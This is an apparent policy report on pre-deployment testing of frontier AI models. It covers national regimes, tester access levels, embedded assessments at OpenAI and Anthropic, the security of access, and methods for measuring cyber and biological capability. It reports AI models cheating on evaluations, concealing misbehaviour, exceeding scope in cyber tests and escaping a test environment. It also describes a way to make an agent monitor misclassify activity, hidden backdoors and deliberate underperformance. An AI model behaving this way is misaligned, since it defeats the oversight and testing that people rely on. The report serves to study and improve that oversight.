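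Under the next article, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, including for refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

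These are the strongest formal powers over dangerous capabilities in any of the four systems, but they don't require a government test before launch. A developer that has done its own evaluations and submitted its report doesn't have to wait for approval. The office might not start an evaluation until millions of people are using the model. At that point, a closed model's safeguards can still be changed or the service shut down, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

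Signatories of the code send their full model reports to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. They publish summaries where that is necessary to assess or reduce a risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

### China's assessment before launch

Of the four systems, only China's requires a public service to complete an official procedure before it can lawfully launch. This requirement comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023. In practice, the measures cover general chatbots for the public in mainland China, but not a company's research or internal use.

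The provider first assesses its service, alone or with a hired assessor, and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials there check the documents and test the model with their own questions before the case goes to the national office. The Interim Measures set no time limit for this review. If the service fails, the provider must correct it and try again. The authorities can also suspend a service that breaks the rules after launch. The agency publishes a list of registered services, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024, but it does not publish how each one performed.

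A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks that assessors look for, in five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values". The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as the theft of trade secrets, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. It can refuse no more than 5% of a set of permissible questions on subjects such as Chinese history and politics, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

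Dangerous capabilities receive much less attention. The same document urges providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025. China's separate AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons and loss of control at greater length, but it is guidance and not a condition for launch.

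A Chinese registration is therefore weak evidence about hacking or weapons. The method suits the agency's purpose, which is to find out what a chatbot will say when a member of the public asks a forbidden question. In the terms used for other government tests, it is mostly a safeguard test and leaves the model's capability largely unexamined.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
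|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test | A developer's agreement; for the June order, a high score on a classified cyber benchmark | A developer's agreement | Inadequate documents or a possible systemic risk | The planned launch of a public service that could influence opinion |
| Who runs it | CAISSI under the agreements; the NSA decides which models the order covers | AI Security Institute | The developer; the AI Office or its experts may add their own evaluation | The provider or a hired assessor, then the Cyberspace Administration |
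| Risks covered | Cyber, biological and chemical under the agreements; only cyber under the order | Cyber, biological, chemical and loss of control | The same, plus harmful manipulation | Mainly forbidden content, discrimination and infringement of rights |
| How long it lasts | No announced period under the agreements; up to 30 days under the order | By negotiation | The office sets a deadline for access | No limit in the rules |
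| After a bad result | No veto, but informal requests and other laws such as export controls | Advice to the developer and ministers | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines | No launch, or suspension of the service |
| What is published | No model reports since the pause of June 2026, and no framework as of mid-October | Methods and selected results | Summaries by developers, where necessary | A list of registered services |

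### The case for compulsory testing

The main argument for legally requiring companies to submit models for testing is that a voluntary system fails when it is most needed. A company that takes safety seriously will probably submit its model, while one in financial trouble or in a hurry may not. The five largest American developers all had agreements in May 2026, so refusal is not yet the main problem. But any of them could withdraw, and a new competitor could decline to join.

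Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed such a duty in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories already do classified work on weapons. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request. Those that deployed a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill covers risks including loss of control, which the June 2026 order leaves out. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

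A more recent proposal would make the NSA's role compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and before deploying substantially modified versions. They would also have to supply information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to check whether a model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, the developer could deploy the model only after following the agency's recommendations.

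Gottheimer accepts that private testing organisations can help developers but argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. They also depend on the companies that invite them. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluators, but that either company can limit what these evaluators see or stop working with them. Government staff with a legal right of access would not need the companies' permission.

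Another argument for legislation is that it could restrain the government. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a vote by which Congress could overrule him. A developer in the position OpenAI was in last June would then know the rules and could appeal. This argument appeals to people who distrust the current administration, but it applies to any president who could otherwise delay a product with an informal request.

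### The case against, and where it is weak

The most common objection to testing before release is that it delays launches. Sacks called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because developers could fit the review into their launch preparations. He relayed legal advice that the order meant calendar days, not business days. A month is still a long time when competitors release models every few weeks, and a delay also keeps a better defensive tool from the people who protect hospitals and banks.

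The American AI Security Act lets a developer deploy its model if the government doesn't finish its review in time. That limits the delay to about two months, but it makes the system depend on how many capable testers the government has, because an overworked agency would miss deadlines and let models be deployed without a finished review. The American centre, with $10 million a year, would be a poor basis for such a system, and nobody outside the government can say how many people the NSA could assign to the work.

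Another objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. OpenAI proposed mandatory testing by CAISI in June 2026, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that the company had both real safety concerns and a business interest. A review costs a large developer little relative to its revenue but could seriously burden a small one, and it could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by covering only the largest systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and only if an operator earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering the system to others. Such limits protect small companies, but they also exempt dangerous models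 that are cheap to train or newly released.

Critics also fear that a compulsory test by an intelligence agency would be too secretive. It would probably disclose even less than the reports CAISI used to publish, and a developer might lose months to a finding it could neither see nor dispute. This objection applies to one way of designing the test, since a statute could require the testers to publish an outline of their methods and give the developer reasons for their findings. The present voluntary system already has a secret benchmark and an unpublished framework.

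The loss of expertise is harder to fix with a better law. The companies hold much of the knowledge needed for a good test. Developers give testers versions with fewer safeguards and tell them which tools bring out a model's full ability, and they may share less if their answers could be used to block a launch. People who understand the models also tend to have worked for the companies that build them, which can keep them out of government jobs. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to lead CAISI in April 2026. The administration removed him after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. His successor left within months.

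Making tests mandatory would also leave some of the weaknesses that the Congressional Research Service found in the June order. A law can stop developers from declining a test, but testers may still have too little time or look for the wrong thing. Several current bills would miss the kind of incident that drew Congress's interest. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in such a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

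### What the new Congress might do

More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The elections gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so a testing law would need some Republican support. It would then need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

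Republican support is possible. Every major proposal described here has sponsors from both parties except Lieu's planned bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which he is still drafting. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The president is a bigger obstacle. He has resisted measures he thinks would hold the industry back, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (early December).

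The parties also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Senate draft would do so, as would parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that bill in July. In November, Trahan outlined a revision under which federal law would replace only weaker state rules. Lieu also wants to let states set stricter rules. Developers would prefer one set of rules, so supporters of compulsory testing may be able to offer an override of state laws in exchange for a testing requirement.

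Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government. House Democrats have not decided which committee would write one. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. The administration's next statement on the subject should come in early February 2027, when the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created in October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

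## What access testers get, and for how long

A legal right to test a model doesn't settle what the developer must hand over. The developer might give testers the same interface that customers use, a version that doesn't refuse requests, the model's written reasoning, permission to retrain it, or the weights. It might also let them read internal documents and talk to staff. Each kind of access is a separate decision, and each lets testers answer questions they couldn't answer otherwise.

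### From an interface to the weights

The simplest arrangement is an account on the developer's API before launch. OpenAI has given outside teams access to early checkpoints this way since GPT-4. With an ordinary interface, testers can find out what a customer could get from the model, including by jailbreaking it, but when the model refuses a request, they can't tell whether it would have been able to carry it out.

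Testers can answer that question with a reduced-safeguard version, but these versions differ. In some, the developer has only switched off the filters around the model, so the model may still refuse because of its training. A "helpful-only" version never had the training that teaches refusal. Testers need to know which kind they have, because a low score on the first kind may reflect refusals rather than inability.

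The model's full written reasoning, which customers may see only in summary, helps testers work out whether the model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. Testers often can't tell from the final answer alone.

Permission to fine-tune lets testers examine what the model could do if someone trained it further. This matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model through a service. A related form of access shows testers the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a model would write a particular dangerous instruction once in 10,000 attempts. Testers who can only read answers would need about 10,000 attempts to see it once. With access to the probabilities, they could calculate that rate from a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of the instruction's tokens.

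With access to the weights and the calculations inside the model, testers can look for behaviour that no prompt has yet triggered. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase. Testers who can only send prompts would have to guess the phrase, but access to the model's internals lets them search for signs of the backdoor more directly. The developer can let testers run these experiments on its own servers, so they don't need their own copy of the weights.

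Testers can learn things from a developer's documents and staff that they can't learn from the model. They can use a list of the dangerous subjects in the training data to decide where to look. The system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation) may explain why a model declined a task. If the developer's own test results contradict the testers' results, that is a reason to check both. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Such an assurance is easy to provide, but the testers have to take it on trust.

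Developers usually attach conditions to the confidential information they give testers. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's full reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

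### How much access testers have had

There is no agreed standard for what access testers get or for how long. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make it more precise.

At Access Level 1, testers can question the model through an interface and read its reasoning. They also get a helpful-only version and can switch the filters off. The developer gives them the system prompt, basic facts about the training data and a description of the safeguards. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, the filters' responses and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. At Level 3, testers can examine and alter the model's internal calculations, and they see full internal reports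 and a breakdown of the training data. Testers get at least 20 business days at Levels 1 and 2, which is the period the code describes as appropriate for most evaluations, and longer at Level 3.

The reduced-safeguard version and the visible reasoning are in the lowest level of access, which Charnock and colleagues consider the minimum under the code. Some tests have fallen short of that minimum, at least in the time allowed. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Britain's AISI was among those testing Sonnet 4.5, so government testers did not always get more time. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days or more than minimal information about training data, and no outside evaluator that had worked with the full internals of a closed model.

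They relied on public documents from before 2026, so governments may have received more than anyone has published. Governments have clearly received more on safeguards, since OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American bodies several versions of their filters, along with known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned to individual requests. This is close to Level 2, though only for one part of the system.

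The American centre says less about its access than about its agreements. It frequently gets versions of models with reduced safeguards, and experts from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST doesn't say whether the centre can read the models' full reasoning or fine-tune them.

The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so testers there can't call the developer's API. Instead, the model has to run on computers inside the secure network, which need a copy of the weights. Testers may still only be able to send prompts, but the government facility holding that copy has to protect it.

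The drawbacks of a longer test are that it may delay the launch, takes up more of the developer's staff time, and leaves more time for the model to change before customers get it. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days, or roughly 20 to 22 working days, so a review would have to use nearly all of that time to meet the European minimum.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short test. Token probabilities, for instance, give more precise results from fewer attempts. But a team with five days can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal documents. Extra time does less to make up for limited access, since a team that can only send prompts may never find a backdoor, however long it has.

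### One week or one month

Suppose a company is about to launch a model that is good at finding flaws in software. A government team has one week to test it through an ordinary interface. The team gives it 100 hacking exercises already used on earlier models. The new model solves 30, fails 30 and refuses 40.

By the end of the week, the team can report that customers will be able to get at least this much help, and can compare the score with those of earlier models. It can also try known jailbreaks and tell the developer which ones work. But even if all 30 failures were genuine, the model's score without refusals could be anywhere from 30 to 70. Some failures may instead have come from crashes in the team's software, and the team may not have time to fix it and rerun those exercises.

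If the same team had a month and a version of the model with reduced safeguards, it would start with the 40 exercises that the model refused. If the model solved 25 of them, its score would rise to 55, and the team would know that the safeguards had masked nearly half of the model's ability on these tasks.

The extra weeks let the team repeat difficult exercises. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, ten attempts will all fail in about 60% of cases, and the team may conclude that the task is beyond the model. With 100 attempts, the chance of seeing no success is below 1%. This matters because a real attacker can also keep trying. The team can also read the records of failed attempts, give the model better tools where it got stuck, and build a longer exercise that resembles a company's network. It can then return to the protected version and focus its jailbreaks on the requests it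 now knows to be dangerous.

Charnock and colleagues likewise write that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on existing tests. Even after the month, the team couldn't say what the model would do after fine-tuning, which it would need to know if the company planned to publish the weights. It also wouldn't learn how the company's own staff use the model or who monitors it.

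METR ran into this last limit with GPT-5.6 Sol. It saw the model cheat on tests, and OpenAI told it about attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such obvious problems had come to light, since OpenAI's monitoring was evidently catching something. But a later model that showed fewer problems might have improved, or might have learned to avoid the monitoring. METR says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't determine which, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

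### The security cost of access

Anyone who steals a tester's login gets the tester's access. If that access includes a version of the model with reduced safeguards, the thief, or a dishonest tester, can get help with an attack without having to bypass any filters.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to map these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google and after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their matrix pairs seven kinds of access with risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure, and rates most pairs low, medium or high. The ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies, and some of the attacks remain hypothetical. The report covers private evaluators, not government regulators, but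 a government team with the same access would create many of the same risks.

An ordinary interface is among the safest kinds of access, but it still carries risks. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of jailbreaks as high, because testers learn exactly which refusals fail. They rate the risk of theft as medium, because someone could collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model to imitate them (distillation).

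Letting testers read the model's internals raises the risk ratings for theft and accidental exposure to high. A person with the weights can copy them, and a badly configured storage folder can expose them to strangers. More limited access can also reveal secrets, as when researchers used token probabilities to work out parts of a commercial model's internal design.

The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access in the matrix. An intruder could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor, and later users would have no obvious sign of it. A developer can contain much of this risk by letting testers alter only a separate copy that it never deploys. Sharing documents is also risky, because details of the training method could help a competitor build a similar model, and a list of failed safeguard tests would be useful to an attacker.

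Most of the protections that Hurel and colleagues recommend are familiar from ordinary computer security. The developer should give testers only the access that their task requires, make them log in with physical security keys, and set accounts to expire automatically. It should keep weights in secure hardware that prevents anyone from exporting them. Both sides should screen staff, review records of what testers did, and close accounts when the work ends. Contracts should require testers to report breaches and destroy data afterwards. The report acknowledges that too much restriction can make testers miss problems by keeping them out of the relevant part of a system.

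These measures mostly guard against human thieves and careless employees. But a model can also cause trouble during a test, as it did in the Hugging Face attack and in a government tester's evaluation. On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the permitted scope in some runs of a routine cyber evaluation. According to OpenAI, the institute had started the evaluation on 25 July in controlled environments that imitate real networks. OpenAI promised clearer procedures for reporting and escalating such incidents. The same month, the press reported that a Meta model had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and broken into another company's systems. A tester who asks for a more capable, less restricted model therefore also needs an environment that can contain it.

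### Working inside the developer

Developers can reduce some of these risks with embedded assessments. In these, outside evaluators work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents on much the same terms as its employees, usually in its offices. They use the company's computers, and sensitive material doesn't have to cross the internet.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The evaluator found that changing one software setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, making it much less likely that anyone would check that activity. A tester with an API account would have had no reason to look for this flaw, and METR thought it would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

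In a September 2026 paper on embedded assessment, Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle in advance.

| Question | Range of options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Any internal system or practice | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions, and whether models behave as intended |
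| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | Access equal to that of employees doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after an event or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| What are the terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Terms agreed beforehand, with reasons for any refusal |
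| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | Detailed reports at least every quarter |
| Who hears of serious problems? | Nobody formally, a senior employee, the board or a government | A senior employee, then the board, and a government if they fail to act |

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, checkpoints and training data.

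Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two have also agreed in outline on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. Transluce, a research laboratory, has about six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and a longer study is planned for early 2027. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

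The agreements give outsiders far more access than an API account does, but less than an employee has. Apollo can speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects, although it may suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not just because it is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of an evaluator's team. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

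The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept its promise of employee-level access. He notes that none of the four assignments is to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made a similar complaint and said the terms would make it easy to hide problems. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans further embedded work. These criticisms are fair, because an evaluator who sees only agreed models and talks only to selected staff is unlikely to find problems that nobody anticipated.

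Limits on what testers can publish are another weakness. In a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher on site, with an escort and a company device that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Apollo's terms are better in this respect because they let it explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce, however, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

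Government testers don't appear to have a comparable arrangement. NIST's announcement of the American agreements doesn't mention officials working inside a company. The EU AI Office has the right to demand a model and its source code, but that right doesn't include a plan to station inspectors. The September paper's recommendations involve governments only when a company has failed to deal with a serious problem.

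Government inspectors already do this kind of work routinely at nuclear plants, banks and food factories. Banks must give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable office and let them read the relevant systems during on-site inspections. Government staff inside an AI developer could combine that kind of access with their security clearances. They would need rules to stop them from taking one company's secrets to another. In the United States, some senior bank examiners already may not accept paid work at banks they supervised until one year after they leave their posts.

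## How tests measure dangerous capabilities, and what they miss

Access only helps if the testers have good tests. To measure dangerous capabilities, they use sets of questions, tasks for AI agents, simulated computer networks, trials with human volunteers, and probing by experts. These take anywhere from hours to months. The AI Security Institute starts with automated tests, which it can finish in a few days. If these show something worrying, it adds manual work, and for the largest jumps in capability it may spend several weeks on expert probing or human trials. This saves time, but a dangerous model that does badly in the automated tests might never reach the more thorough ones. The institute considers how often that would happen an open question.

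The joint American and British reports of late 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 describe step by step how government testers work, so they are still useful even though those models are now far behind the frontier.

### Question sets

The simplest test is an exam. To test Sonnet on biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The testers chose five of its eight categories, with 1,166 questions in total (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In some questions, the model had to interpret a DNA sequence or a table from a research paper, and in others it had to find the fault in a laboratory protocol. The testers compared Sonnet's percentage of correct answers with that of biologists with doctorates. Sonnet did much worse than the biologists on protocols, scientific figures and cloning (assembling pieces of DNA). It did about as well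 as they did on tables and, with software tools, slightly better on sequences.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's knowledge. With four options, guessing alone scores about 25%, and a model with a little knowledge can score higher by eliminating wrong answers. The British institute therefore also asks open-ended questions. Another model marks the answers using instructions written by experts, and the institute checks these marks against those of human experts. If a question set is public, its answers may also have been in the model's training data.

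But the main source of error is the gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work. A very low score is somewhat reassuring, since a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to help much in a laboratory. Once a model matches the experts, its score is a poor guide to the danger, because laboratory work also takes practical skill and judgement. The American institute recommended laboratory studies with human participants for such models.

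### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model has to do something rather than describe it. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a command, such as an instruction to scan a computer for open connections. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual machine, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This continues until the model finds a hidden piece of text, called a "flag", or reaches a limit, which was 100 messages in the American tests.

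The American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges from a benchmark called Cybench. The model solved 45% of the challenges at least once (Pass@10), and its average success rate on a single attempt (Pass@1) was about 35% (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Pass@10 is more relevant to an attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't, while Pass@1 is more relevant to one who has a single chance.

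With so few tasks, small differences between models mean little. The best of the other models solved 35% of the challenges in ten attempts, but both scores had a standard error of about eight percentage points, because another selection of 40 challenges could have given different results. The British institute chose its own 47 challenges and had kept 32 of them private. Sonnet solved 36% of the challenges that required the skills of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, in the November report and 46% in the December report. The institute had only 13 or 14 challenges at that level, so each one changed the score by more than seven points.

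The software that connects the model to its tools is a major source of error. The early version of o1 often made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added ways to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. In the Sonnet test, the model sometimes found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous, so the British testers corrected those scores by hand.

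Cheating can inflate a score. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym runs had also found a way around their tasks. Testers therefore have to read the records of successful attempts as well as failed ones.

A test can also become too easy. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving all six of the British institute's longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. This shows that the model's ability exceeds the test, but not by how much.

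### Simulated networks

Most capture-the-flag tasks test one or two skills, while a real attack may require dozens of steps across many computers. Testers imitate this with a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent has to carry out a whole attack. The British institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial scouting to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The institute records how many steps the agent completes and how often it reaches the end.

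Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

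The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This range includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint had failed this range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial ones, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment. In long tests, one difficult early step can often hide what the model would have done later.

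The main weakness of both ranges is that no security team responds to the attack. The agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The British institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

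Other researchers have begun to add defences to their tests. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), AI agents could change their attack code to get past a computer's defences, but they left warning signs that defenders could notice. Their results also varied greatly between runs, and they struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. In RAND's tests, one model saved time and money by using another model's progress on the same target. A test that starts every agent on an untouched system would miss this.

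Testing models on simulated networks with no defenders is still useful, because criminals can target a small company with no security staff instead of a well-protected bank. An automated attacker could search thousands of companies to find one.

### Trials with human volunteers

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly split volunteers into a group that can use AI models and a group that has only the ordinary internet. Both groups attempt the same harmless tasks, chosen to resemble the steps of a dangerous project.

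*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they chose their own materials from an inventory.

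Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers decided before the trial began that their main measure of success would be completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

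Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. These are too few successes to show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The tasks proved harder than that, and the researchers calculated that a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

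Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the range around that estimate is wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, and the analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one because they devised it after seeing the data.

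The researchers had picked these models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, but in the laboratory the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to analyse, so they may have missed some of the available help. But the participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the others.

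The largest source of error in such trials is the small number of successes. To get more, the researchers would have needed many more participants, more time or easier tasks. Trials are also slow. This one lasted eight weeks, longer than the 30 days that the American executive order allows for testing, and newer models were available when the results appeared in February 2026. The trial also didn't measure the worst case, since the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. A determined group with some expertise might get more out of the same models. On the other hand, such a group would have to obtain the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which the trial provided.

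### Probing by experts

Governments and companies also ask specialists to try out a model and judge how much it could help someone do something dangerous. This is called expert red-teaming, a term that also covers attempts to break a model's safeguards. The specialist may start with a particular step in a crime or a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets.

OpenAI hired experts from Signature Science, a life sciences and national security company, to examine whether a version of o1 without the final safeguards could help design new chemical or biological weapons. The experts rated the risk medium in 22 of 34 scenarios and low in the other 12. They found that the model could summarise published literature on new threats but gave no significant help in designing a workable one beyond what existing resources offered.

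These ratings are judgements, so 22 out of 34 doesn't mean the model is dangerous 65% of the time. The result depends heavily on the expert. A virologist may notice an error that would ruin a novice's experiment, or fill in a missing step without realising that a novice couldn't. The British institute says it usually tests each scenario only once, because expert time is scarce. A second expert or conversation might lead to a different rating.

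The institute has a more systematic version for hacking tasks. In the Sonnet test, when the model failed a task on its own, a tester gave it hints or corrected a wrong step to find out how little help it needed. For example, the tester might describe the weakness in a program and see whether the model could then exploit it. If it could, an attacker who already knew about the weakness could use the model to exploit it, even though the automated test had recorded a failure.

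### Why a failure proves little

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If the model solves a task without cheating, testers know it can solve that task under those conditions. Testers learn much less from a failure. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it confusing instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. It may also have refused, or even failed on purpose.

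Testers try to raise the lower bound through elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capability. They rewrite prompts, change the settings that control how random the answers are, remove safeguards, train the model further on similar tasks, and build software that lets it use tools or manage files. In the Sonnet test, the American institute gave the model a programming environment with biology software for the questions about DNA and protein sequences. The model's score on those questions rose from well below the human experts' score to above it, although its weights hadn't changed. The same tools made no clear difference to its score on cloning.

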